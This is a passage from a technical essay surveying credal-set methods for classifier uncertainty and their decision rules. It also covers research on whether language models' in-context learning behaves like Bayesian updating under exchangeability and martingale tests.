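Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep ordinary outputs and change only the training. *Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the worst expected loss over a range of possible test distributions. Their method, CreDRO, approximates this by training each ensemble member only on the fraction of each batch with the highest loss. The fractions are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1, so in an ensemble of five with batches of 128, the members learn from 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples. The lowest and highest predictions then form a box, as in the wrapper. This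 is meant to make disagreement between members reflect different assumptions about how far future data will differ from the training data, as well as different random seeds. On CIFAR-10, CreDRO took about 5% longer to train than a plain ensemble of five, and a credal deep ensemble took about 8% longer.

All these ensembles run every member for each prediction. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, instead train one student network to reproduce the wrapped ensemble. For C classes the student has 2C + 1 outputs: a representative distribution, a width for each class, and one number for how far up each range the representative probability lies. Its loss is the log loss on the distribution plus squared errors on the widths and on that number. The student classified the CIFAR-10 test images in 2.3 seconds, while the five teacher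 networks took 11.1 seconds. Training the student for one epoch took about as long as training all five teachers for one epoch, and the teachers must be trained first.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops random-set networks, which output a *belief* value for groups of classes as well as single ones. Belief in "cat or dog" can be high while belief in each animal is low, if the evidence narrows the answer to those two but doesn't separate them. The probability of cat then lies between the belief in cat and 1 minus the belief in the group of all other classes. Ten classes form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the developer uses a small selection, such as 20. In training, the label "cat" becomes a target of 1 for cat and every selected group that contains it, and 0 for the rest. The method uses one network with a wider last layer. Manchingal also adapted it to the language model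 Llama 2. The adapted model outputs beliefs about the next token but converts them to a single distribution before sampling.

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, define the set by asking which models fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. If L(h) is the probability that model h gives to the training labels, they keep every model with

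L(h) / L(best) ≥ α.

If a coin lands heads in 6 of 10 tosses, the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6. With α = 0.9, the set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67. A fair coin is included only if α is 0.82 or lower. A neural network can represent too many models to search them all, so Löhr and colleagues train a best model and then an ensemble whose members stop early, at different relative likelihoods between α and 1. Each member starts by giving almost all the probability to one class. The class varies across the ensemble because members that start alike tend to end up close together. Training took about 7% longer than for a plain ensemble.

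*Decalibration* keeps the likelihood threshold but trains no new models. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) take one trained classifier and add a constant t to the score of one class on every input. They raise t until the likelihood of the training labels falls to α times its original value, which gives the upper bound on that class's probability, then lower t in the same way to get the lower bound. The method needs labelled data and the model's raw scores but not its weights, so they could use it on TabPFN, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table from examples in its input.

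The most recent of these methods returns to counting. In CreWare, which Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, introduce, a trained network turns each input into an internal representation, and the method compares this with the representations of the training examples. Each example gets a similarity weight between 0 and 1. The sum of the weights, e, acts as the number of relevant cases, and the set contains every distribution p for which

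KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e.

Here p̂ is the weighted frequency of each class among the training examples, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For two equally frequent classes and α = 0.95, the range is 0.34 to 0.66 when e = 1, 0.45 to 0.55 when e = 10, and 0.48 to 0.52 when e = 100. The method needs one pass through the network plus the comparison with the training examples.

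### Choosing with a set

*Interval dominance* discards a class if its upper bound is below another class's lower bound. In the opening example it removes C, whose upper bound of 0.25 is below A's lower bound of 0.30. The ranges for A and B overlap, so both stay. *Maximality* discards a class only if some other class is more probable under every distribution in the set. *E-admissibility* keeps a class only if it is the most probable under at least one distribution. These two rules also leave A and B, since A is the most probable under the first distribution and B is under the second.

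Different rules can keep different classes. Suppose two ensemble members assign classes A, B and C probabilities of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.38, 0.30, 0.32). Both rank A first, and so does every weighted average of them, so maximality over the convex hull keeps only A. Interval dominance also keeps B, because B's upper bound of 0.40 is above A's lower bound of 0.38. Maximality over the box keeps B too, because the box contains (0.38, 0.40, 0.22), where B is more probable than A. A developer who reports "the classes that survive" therefore has to say which rule and which set produced them.

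When two classes remain, the system can output both, which is called *set-valued prediction*. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct single answer scores 1 and a two-class answer that includes the truth scores 0.65. Under the average distribution in the opening example, answering "A or B" has an expected score of 0.65 × 0.84 = 0.55, compared with 0.425 for answering A. A classifier that used only that distribution would therefore also answer "A or B", so a two-class answer is not evidence that a system uses a credal set.

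The worst-case rule is the same as the maxmin rule, and machine-learning papers often call it Γ-maximin. It chooses B, whose lowest probability is 0.38, over A, whose lowest is 0.30. Averaging chooses A, because its average probability is 0.425 and B's is 0.415. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) points out that lower and upper probabilities over a convex hull always occur at the original members, so there is no need to search the interior. The rules can also differ on *abstention*. If referring the case to a person is worth a guaranteed 0.40, the averaging system answers A and the worst-case system refers the case.

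One choice of B does not show which rule produced it, since a pessimistic single prior at (0.37, 0.38, 0.25) would lead to the same choice. As with the urns, complementary bets distinguish the two. Under the worst-case rule, a bet on A is worth 0.30 and a bet against A is worth 0.45, for a total of 0.75, whereas under a single prior the two values would sum to 1.

The worst-case rule can even choose an option that is not best under any distribution in the set. In the earlier example, the event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the agent can bet on it, bet against it, or take a known 0.4 chance of the same prize. Whatever the true probability, one of the two bets has at least a 0.5 chance of winning, so E-admissibility rules out the known 0.4 chance. The worst-case rule selects it because each bet's chance of winning could be as low as 0.3. Maximality permits all three options,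 since neither bet has a better chance than 0.4 under every distribution in the set.

In all these systems, training determines the set of probabilities, and the designer makes the system cautious by choosing a decision rule that ranks options by their worst case. With the same weights and a best-case rule, the system would seek out ambiguity. A credal classifier that avoids unknown odds is therefore not evidence that training a network produces ambiguity aversion.

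The rule in the 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues makes the designer's role explicit through two settings, α and τ. α controls the size of the credal set. τ is the fraction of worst outcomes whose average loss the system is meant to keep low, a standard criterion called conditional value-at-risk. With τ = 1, the rule minimises worst-case expected loss, so it is averse to ambiguity but neutral towards risk. With α = 1, the set shrinks to one distribution, and only risk aversion remains.

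They tested the two parts in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and is better on average than a safe detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The agents planned from a fixed record in which each hazardous cell appeared k times. An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. An agent that used observed crash frequencies and was averse to bad outcomes also took it when k was small, because it estimated the risk as zero when the record contained no crashes. The agent with a credal set and the same aversion never crashed.

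The comparison shows that the set improves on observed frequencies, which are a weak baseline. The experiment did not include a single-prior agent that starts with every crash probability equally plausible. Such an agent would estimate the risk of a cell at 1/(k + 2) after k safe crossings, or 0.14 after five. With the same aversion to bad outcomes, it might also have avoided the short route.

### The same predictions as a set and as a distribution

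Finding out what a set adds requires holding the predictions fixed, as Wang and colleagues did in their February 2026 comparison of set-based and distribution-based representations. They trained six kinds of model: deep ensembles, three ensemble variants that need less compute, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. Each gave between 4 and 10 predictions per input. The researchers treated these predictions once as an equally weighted distribution and once as a box, then scored the uncertainty with three measures for each representation.

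For the distribution, the measures were mutual information, a version of it that uses variance in place of entropy, and the Wasserstein distance, which here means how far the predictions lie from the best central one. For the box they used:

- the *entropy difference*, the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest;
- *maximum mean imprecision*, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes;
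- the *generalised Hartley measure*, which captures support for a group of classes that doesn't extend to any smaller group within it.

In the opening example, the lower probability of "A or B" is 0.75, but the lower bounds for A and B add up to 0.68. The remaining 0.07 supports the pair without favouring either class. Another 0.18 supports "A or C" in the same way. Each amount is multiplied by log₂ 2 = 1 bit because each pair contains two classes, so the generalised Hartley measure is 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25 bits.

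The systems were tested on two tasks. In selective prediction, the system rejects the inputs it is most uncertain about, and the score is its average accuracy on the rest as the rejected share grows. In detection, the score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives six of the results as percentages, averaged over the six kinds of model and ten runs of each.

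| Measure | Selective: CIFAR-10 | Selective: tissue slides, new scanners | Detecting house numbers | Detecting clothing | Detecting corrupted ship images | Detecting ships from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution: mutual information | 98.1 | 96.4 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 86.9 |
| Distribution: variance | 98.2 | 96.7 | 76.9 | 84.7 | 83.0 | 86.6 |
| Distribution: Wasserstein | 98.2 | 96.8 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
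| Set: entropy difference | 97.6 | 96.1 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| Set: maximum mean imprecision | 98.2 | 96.8 | 80.4 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| Set: generalised Hartley | 98.2 | 96.8 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 88.6 |

In pairwise significance tests, the distribution-based Wasserstein distance did best on all four selective-prediction datasets in the main experiments, and the set-based generalised Hartley measure did best on all four detection datasets. The differences in selective prediction were tiny, partly because the models were already very accurate. Further experiments that swapped the familiar and unfamiliar datasets supported the same conclusions.

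The choice of uncertainty measure mattered more than the choice between set and distribution. On house numbers, the best set measure was 1.3 points ahead of the best distribution measure, but the best and worst measures within each representation were about 5 points apart. Many papers compare mutual information for an ensemble with the entropy difference for a credal set. With those measures, the credal set was 1.4 points ahead on house numbers and 3.2 points behind on corrupted ship images, although the underlying predictions were the same.

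### Gains from the set and gains from training

Wang and colleagues also scored a robustly trained ensemble without turning it into a set, so CreDRO's results can separate the effect of the training from the effect of the set. The familiar photographs came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. With 20 members, the plain ensemble had an AUROC of 90.6%. Turning a plain ensemble into a set raised this to 91.6%, as did robust training without a set. Doing both gave 92.5%. The set and the training each appear to add about one percentage point, but the sets were scored with the entropy difference and the other ensembles with mutual information, so part of the set's gain may come from the measure.

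On house numbers, CreDRO's AUROC was 97.4%, against 94.8% for the plain ensemble. It was also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.38% against 0.51%. That error was calculated from the members' average prediction, so the set of probabilities did not contribute to the improvement.

CreDRO's lead over the wrapper may not be robust. In the benchmark that Löhr and colleagues ran for CreWare, CreDRO and the wrapper both had an AUROC of 91.8% on CIFAR-100, and they had 97.2% and 97.1% on house numbers. CreWare had 93.1% on CIFAR-100 and 98.0% on house numbers.

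The distilled credal student outperforms its teacher, but by less when the teacher uses its better uncertainty score. With a network called VGG16, the student's epistemic uncertainty detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.6%, against 90.0% for the five-member teacher. The teacher's total entropy, which needs no credal set, reached 91.5%. With ResNet50, a larger pretrained network, the student reached 96.7%, while the teacher reached 89.5% using mutual information and 94.9% using total entropy. Using total entropy for the teacher therefore cuts the student's lead with ResNet50 by about three quarters, from 7.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

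With VGG16, the student's calibration error was 6.7%, much worse than its teacher's 1.5%. An ordinary single network had an error of 6.4%, and a student trained only on the ensemble's average had 6.9%, so the loss seems to come from replacing five networks with one. Wang and colleagues note that this error measure suits single distributions and that a fair comparison needs a version for credal sets. A system that acts on the student's representative distribution would still be overconfident or underconfident by the measured 6.7%.

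Tolloso and Bacciu found less benefit from adding a credal set after training. They compared graph networks on six datasets by how well epistemic uncertainty detected nodes from classes absent in training. Wrapping an ordinary ensemble in a credal set lowered the AUROC on five of the six, in one case from 72.1% to 57.7%. Two designs trained to output intervals had mixed results. On the four datasets where neighbouring nodes tend to differ, one design did better than the plain ensemble every time, while the other did much better on two and slightly worse on two. On a network of co-authors, where neighbours are usually alike, the plain ensemble had an AUROC of 94.8%, while the interval networks had 50.7% and 70.9%.

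### Checking a set against data

A dataset usually records one outcome per item, which is not enough to tell whether the set contained the true distribution. Datasets in which many people labelled each item can approximate that distribution. ChaosNLI, for example, has 100 judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another. In their 2025 paper, Löhr and colleagues treated the proportion of judgements for each label as the true distribution. They measured *coverage*, the share of items whose proportions fell inside the set, and *efficiency*, which is 1 minus the average width of the set's probability ranges. Both measures are needed because a set containing every possible distribution has perfect coverage but zero efficiency.

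Several ensemble-based sets were narrow and often wrong. One method that trims outlying members had low coverage at every setting, because the members had been trained alike and their predictions were too similar. Credal deep ensembles produced nearly a single distribution, which their loss encourages by pulling the lower and upper bounds together. The relative-likelihood method could reach high coverage with a lower α, but its ranges became wider. Hofman and colleagues later found that on ChaosNLI the relative-likelihood method's coverage stayed high, while decalibration could be set anywhere from low to high coverage and didn't require an ensemble.

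The human proportions are only a proxy for the true probabilities. With 100 judges and a true proportion of 0.5, sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a narrow set that contains the true proportion will sometimes miss the observed one. People's disagreement about a sentence may also differ from the randomness in the process that a classifier is meant to predict.

A second kind of check needs only ordinary labels. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) tests whether some weighted average of the classifiers is calibrated. If two members always give an event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and it happens half the time, the equally weighted average is calibrated. If it happens 80% of the time, no weighted average is calibrated, so the set is wrong. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) lets the weights vary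 from input to input, which allows for a set whose best member differs between regions of the data. A valid set must pass, but passing doesn't prove that a set is valid. A set of all distributions would pass easily, so this test also needs to be paired with a measure of the set's width.

### Whether width measures ignorance

The entropy difference is a poor measure of width. For two outcomes, the range from 0.5 to 1 scores 1 bit, the maximum, and so does the range from 0 to 1, although it is twice as wide. The ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.45 to 0.85 are equally wide but score 0.12 and 0.39 bits. The generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width for two outcomes, so they give 0.4 for both of these ranges. With many classes the Hartley measure becomes impractical, because computing it involves every group of classes, and the number of groups doubles with each class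 added.

A better formula cannot correct a set that has the wrong width. The wrapper's ranges can only widen as networks are added to the ensemble, so 20 networks will usually give a larger set than 5, even though both ensembles were trained on the same data. The set can also be too narrow when all the networks converge on the same answer, as in Young's hidden-coin problem, where the wrapper would return a set with almost no width.

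Lowering α widens the relative-likelihood sets and improves their coverage of the true distribution, but it makes them less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On images of house numbers, the AUROC fell from 94.8% at α = 1 to 90.6% at 0.8 and 58.2% at 0.2. A low α admits poorly fitting models, which disagree about familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones.

A limitation of decalibration is that it gives the same range to all inputs with the same prediction. If the classifier gives a class probability p, a shift of t changes it to p·eᵗ / (1 − p + p·eᵗ). The limits on t come from the training data and are the same for every new input. If they are −0.5 and 0.5, every input with a prediction of 0.5 gets the range 0.38 to 0.62. A skin lesion of a type that is malignant half the time would get the same range as one unlike anything in the training data if their predictions matched. This may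 explain why decalibration had an AUROC of 85.9% on CIFAR-100 in the CreWare benchmark, against 91.8% for the wrapper.

CreWare ties the width of its sets to the amount of relevant evidence more directly than the other methods here. Löhr and colleagues tested it on increasingly corrupted images of blood cells. As accuracy fell substantially, CreWare's sets grew much larger, while the sets from earlier methods hardly grew. But CreWare measures similarity in the network's internal representation. If the network maps an unfamiliar cell to the same region as thousands of ordinary ones, the evidence count will be high and the set narrow.

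## Testing whether an in-context learner predicts from a single prior

A language model outputs a single probability for each possible next word, rather than a range. It can still learn from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, if the prompt lists coin flips that mostly landed heads, the model usually raises its forecast of heads. This resembles how an agent with a single prior updates on new data. There is a mathematical reason to expect the resemblance, and researchers have tested how closely it holds.

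### Why log loss favours a Bayesian average

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict the next item in sequences from many tasks. Task θ makes up a share π(θ) of the training mix, and the network sees the items but never the task's identity. Now take all the training sequences that begin with the same history h. By Bayes' rule, a share π(θ | h) of them come from task θ, so the next item is x with frequency

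P(x | h) = Σ_θ π(θ | h) · p(x | θ, h).

This is the Bayesian average, the prediction of an agent whose prior is the training mix. If the network predicts q instead, its expected log loss after h is

−Σ_x P(x | h) log q(x | h) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q).

The network can't change the entropy H(P), and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals P. Training that lowers the log loss therefore moves the network towards the Bayesian average.

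For example, suppose each training sequence consists of draws with replacement from its own urn of 100 balls, and a fair coin flip decides whether that urn holds 30 red balls or 70. Among the sequences that start with red, 70% come from urns with 70 red balls, so the second ball is red in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. The network can learn to forecast 58% just by matching this frequency.

The argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent the average, training gets close to the minimum, and the history is of a kind found in the training mix. It applies only to log loss, so it doesn't cover agents trained to earn reward. The resulting prior is the training mix, regardless of any information about the coin in the prompt.

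In a *prior-fitted network*, the developer chooses that mix deliberately. The developer writes down a prior over datasets, samples a very large number of artificial datasets from it, and trains a transformer to predict some labels in each dataset from the rest. Given a real dataset, the trained network approximates the posterior prediction under that prior in a single pass. TabPFN, the table classifier that Hofman and colleagues applied decalibration to, is one such network, and its developers generated the training tables from random causal models. These networks are useful controls because the prior is known. A small transformer trained on coins whose biases are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 should pass the tests below, and if it fails, either its training or the test is at fault.

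Nobody explicitly specifies the prior of an ordinary language model. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) studied how one could arise from text. In its model of text, each document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs how the words follow one another. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the words so far. Given a prompt that lists names with nationalities ("Albert Einstein was German"), it can infer what the examples share in the same way. Seeing n examples multiplies the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example, wrong to right. If r is −0.5, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight to 0.7% of its starting value.

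But prompts don't look like documents. In a biography, a nationality is rarely followed by somebody else's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the network's top answer still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. The proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly. In experiments with a small artificial language, transformers learned in context, and the hidden concepts in the training text were crucial to this. The order of the examples also affected accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, because order matters in a document, so it should also affect the predictions of a Bayesian who treats the prompt as one.

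### Two properties of a single prior over coins

If every flip of a coin has the same unknown chance of heads and the flips are otherwise independent, a sequence's probability depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order. This property is called *exchangeability*. For example, under a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the forecast of heads after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Heads, heads, tails then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that a person whose forecasts for an endless series of flips are exchangeable must be forecasting as if they had a single prior over the coin's bias.

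The *martingale property* is a weaker condition, which follows from exchangeability. Given the data so far, the forecast for the next flip must equal the forecast for any later flip:

p(Z_{n+1} = z | data) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | data) for every k.

An equivalent statement is that a forecaster can't expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. After 3 heads in 4 flips, a uniform prior gives a forecast of 4/6 = 2/3. Another head would raise it to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The expected next forecast is

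2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3,

the same as the current one.

A forecaster that gives recent flips more weight can pass this test and fail the other. Suppose it keeps running counts of heads and tails, starting at 1 each, and halves both before adding each new flip. After one head the counts are 1.5 and 0.5, so the forecast for heads is 0.75. The next forecast will be 0.875 after a head or 0.375 after a tail, so its expected value is 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.75, which matches the current forecast. But this forecaster gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.047 and tails, heads, heads a probability of 0.078, even though the two sequences differ only in order. A forecaster that always answers 0.6 passes both tests, so a tester also has to check that the forecasts respond to evidence.

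A language model can fail the order test and still predict from a single prior, so failure isn't evidence that it has several. Multiplying a model's successive predictions always gives one joint distribution over whole sequences, and in that sense every language model predicts from a single distribution. Failure shows only that this distribution doesn't describe repeated flips of one fixed coin. For example, someone who thinks the coin may be swapped halfway through would fail the test despite having a single prior.

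### Running the tests

1. State in the prompt that the flips are independent and share one unknown bias, then list the observed flips.
2. Read the model's probability of heads for the next flip directly from its output. If the answer options are letters, ask again with the letters swapped and average the two, which cancels any preference for a letter.
3. For the order test, shuffle the observed flips many times. The forecast should stay the same.
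4. For the one-step martingale test, add a head and read the new forecast, then add a tail instead and read that one. Weight the two by the original forecast and compare the result with it. No sampling is needed.
5. For the longer martingale test, let the model generate many continuations, feeding each flip back into the prompt. The share of heads should be the same on average in the first and second halves.
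6. Compare the forecasts with (k + 1)/(n + 2) or with the forecast under another plausible prior.

Sampling at the wrong temperature can make a perfect Bayesian fail step 5. At temperature 0.5, a model that forecasts heads with probability 2/3 generates heads 80% of the time. After 3 heads in 4 flips, the expected next forecast is then 0.8 × 5/7 + 0.2 × 4/7 = 0.686, and the rise from 2/3 is due entirely to the sampler. Chat formats also cause problems because they mark which text came from the user and which from the model, so the model can distinguish observed flips from generated ones and may treat them differently.

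### What Falck and colleagues found

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the longer test on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used three kinds of artificial data: coin flips with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads; numbers from a bell curve with variance 1; and written records of whether each patient had a fever and whether they had a disease. The prompts stated that the data were independent and identically distributed. To avoid the chat problem, they put each number GPT-4 generated back into the user's part of the prompt.

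For the coin flips and the bell curve, the researchers generated 200 continuations per setting and calculated two statistics. One was the difference between the first and second halves. The other measured whether a generated value predicted a change between later values, which it shouldn't. They compared both statistics with the range that a Bayesian model with a vague prior produced under the same sampling.

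| Data | Observed, then generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50, then 25 | Most models stayed mostly within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 was the main exception, at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin flips | 50, then 100 | Failures became more frequent |
| Coin flips | 100, then 1,000 | Llama 2 and Mistral failed more severely, with a continual drift towards 1 |
| Bell curve, mean −1 | 100, then 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
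| Patient records | 80, then 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

GPT-3.5 failed in another way on the bell curve. A Bayesian who knows the variance is 1 but is unsure of the mean must predict values with a variance slightly above 1, about 1.01 after 100 observations. GPT-3.5's values had a variance of 0.711 (95% confidence interval 0.680 to 0.742), which no prior over the mean can produce. But the models often passed the tests on short continuations when the true mean was 0.

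A third check concerned epistemic uncertainty, which can be inferred from a model's joint forecasts even when it can't be inferred from single ones. In the example with 3 heads in 4 flips, the chance that the next two flips are both heads is 2/3 × 5/7 = 0.476. Subtracting the square of 2/3 leaves 0.032, which is the variance of the belief about the coin's bias. Falck and colleagues estimated the spread of this belief from the generated flips and found that it shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as they added data. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. A strong prior near the truth could explain the overconfidence, but it would also make the spread too small after many flips, when GPT-3.5's was too large. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

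Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their standard is severe for long continuations, because a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The researchers therefore gave more weight to short continuations, where the coin results were mostly good. The failures on the bell curve and the patient records also came from short continuations, so they are the stronger evidence. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. The two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst, which suggests that this training moves a model away from the log-loss optimum. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on data resembling the test, it came closer to the martingale property but still failed some checks.

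A network's training tasks can also cause it to depart from the Bayesian average. Raventós and colleagues (2023), cited by Falck and colleagues, studied networks trained to solve regression problems. Networks trained on few distinct problems predicted like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those problems. When the training problems were varied enough, the networks' predictions departed from that prior, which helped them handle new problems well.

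### Skewed starting beliefs and short memories

If a model begins with a bad prior but updates correctly, its forecasts should become accurate with enough data. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested this on small open models by having them complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model was initially biased towards heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% almost regardless of what the prompt said the coin's chance of heads was. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance was 0% or 100%.

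Examples helped more than descriptions. With Llama 3.1 8B, as few as 3 flips in the prompt improved the forecasts significantly, but even 100 did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mostly to the model's starting beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers. A belief weak enough for 3 flips to shift should have almost no effect after 100. For example, if a model starts with a 0.7 forecast for heads and holds it as firmly as if it had already seen 10 flips, then after 100 flips with 30 heads its forecast should be 37/110, or about 0.34, which is nearly right.

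A short memory fits better, and another of their experiments also suggests one. They gave the models 50 flips of a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads followed by 50 with a 0.25 chance, then fitted a discount γ to each model's forecasts. The discount multiplies both running counts by γ before each new flip, as in the halving example, where γ was 0.5. In the long run the counts sum to 1/(1 − γ), which we can treat as the length of the memory in flips.

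| Model | γ, base model | Memory | γ, instruction-tuned | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 flips | 0.47 | 1.9 flips |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 flips | 0.31 | 1.4 flips |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 flips | 0.91 | 11.2 flips |

With γ at 0.88, forecasts for a fair coin would keep varying, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, no matter how many flips the prompt contained. A Bayesian's forecasts, starting from a uniform prior, would have a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 flips. But the coin in this experiment changed halfway through, so discounting old flips was sensible, and the same models might discount less if told that the coin would stay the same. Instruction tuning made Llama and Gemma discount old flips faster and Mistral discount them more slowly.

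The evidence on model size is also mixed. Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size in a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before any instruction tuning, using propositions and evidence instead of coins. Larger and more capable models updated more coherently.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt at the start removed most of the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

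The model's answers settled down over long runs, but that did not make them accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when the researchers averaged its long runs of answers without the five starting ones. Including those five brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

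### When a forecast is really a guess

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 flips of a coin "with an unknown bias". The smaller models often kept their forecasts too close to 0.5. The larger ones distinguished the coins better, but their forecasts often approached 0 or 1 while the Bayesian forecast remained moderate. Message format had a large effect on small models. On the same flips, the average error of Qwen 2.5 3B was 0.26 when each message contained one flip and 0.15 when each contained ten.

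Samanta and colleagues interpret the extreme forecasts as overconfidence, but their prompt could also explain them. They told the model to predict the next flip with one letter, and took the probability of that letter as the model's belief. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, heads is always the answer most likely to be right, so a model that believed 0.75 and tried to guess correctly would put nearly all its probability on heads. For the sentence completions that Gupta and colleagues used, 0.75 would be the right probability, because the task is to produce a typical continuation. Asking each model for a number as well as a letter would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does, the larger models' extreme outputs could be best guesses based on moderate beliefs.

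A second task in *BayesBench* avoids part of this problem because the model answers two questions about the same evidence. The model saw 50 ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another item. The researchers measured each answer's distance from the Bayesian one on a scale from 0 to 100. Better inference about the user's type did not reliably lead to better predictions of the rating. Between the smallest Llama model and the largest, the distance for the type fell from 61 to 45, but the distance for the rating rose from 28 to 53. Part of the distance was unavoidable because the prompt gave only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions, but this can't explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions.

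### From predicting answers to choosing bets

A single-prior agent chooses between bets by comparing their expected utilities, whereas a language model asked about bets is still predicting text. The log-loss argument applies to the model's answer as it does to a coin flip, but it determines the probability that a writer would give that answer, and the derivation doesn't involve the utility of the prize.

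Suppose the training text contains many answers to Ellsberg's two-urn puzzle, with 60% of the writers choosing the known urn whichever colour wins and the other 40% picking an urn at random. The known urn is then the answer 80% of the time, whether the bet is on red or black, and a network that has reached the minimum log loss gives it a probability of 0.8 in both cases. The same network can forecast red with probability 0.5 from either urn, raise that forecast correctly after each red ball from the unknown urn, and pass every test above. A network that predicts from a single prior over text can therefore show a pattern of choices that no single prior over the urn can produce.

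The frequencies the network can copy depend on the mix of writers. A writer with a single prior who strictly prefers one urn on each bet chooses the known urn for at most one of the colours. If only such people wrote the text, the frequencies of choosing the known urn for the two colours could not sum to more than 1. In the example they sum to 1.6, so some of the writers must be ambiguity-averse or habitually break ties in favour of the known urn.

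In-context learning also affects the choices, because if both questions appear in one conversation, the first answer is evidence about what kind of writer is answering. If the network chose the known urn for red, it should choose it for black with probability 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, up from 0.8. The increase comes only from a better-informed prediction of what comes next, though to a tester it would look like a steadier attitude.

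This argument shows that imitation could produce ambiguity aversion in a single-prior predictor, but not that it does. We don't know the real frequencies in training text, and later training can change a model's answers without changing its forecasts. The next table uses four hypothetical systems facing the two urns to show how a system's choices can fail to match its forecasts.

| System | Forecast of red, unknown urn | Order test | Choice for red | Choice for black |
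|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral single-prior agent | 0.5 | Passes | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Pessimist about red | 0.3 | Passes | Known | Unknown |
| Predictor of ambiguity-averse writers | 0.5 | Passes | Known | Known |
| Neutral agent with a short memory | 0.5 | Fails | Indifferent | Indifferent |

Passing the order test is compatible with three different patterns of choice, and the neutral pattern occurs with both a pass and a failure.

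### Do a model's probabilities explain its decisions?

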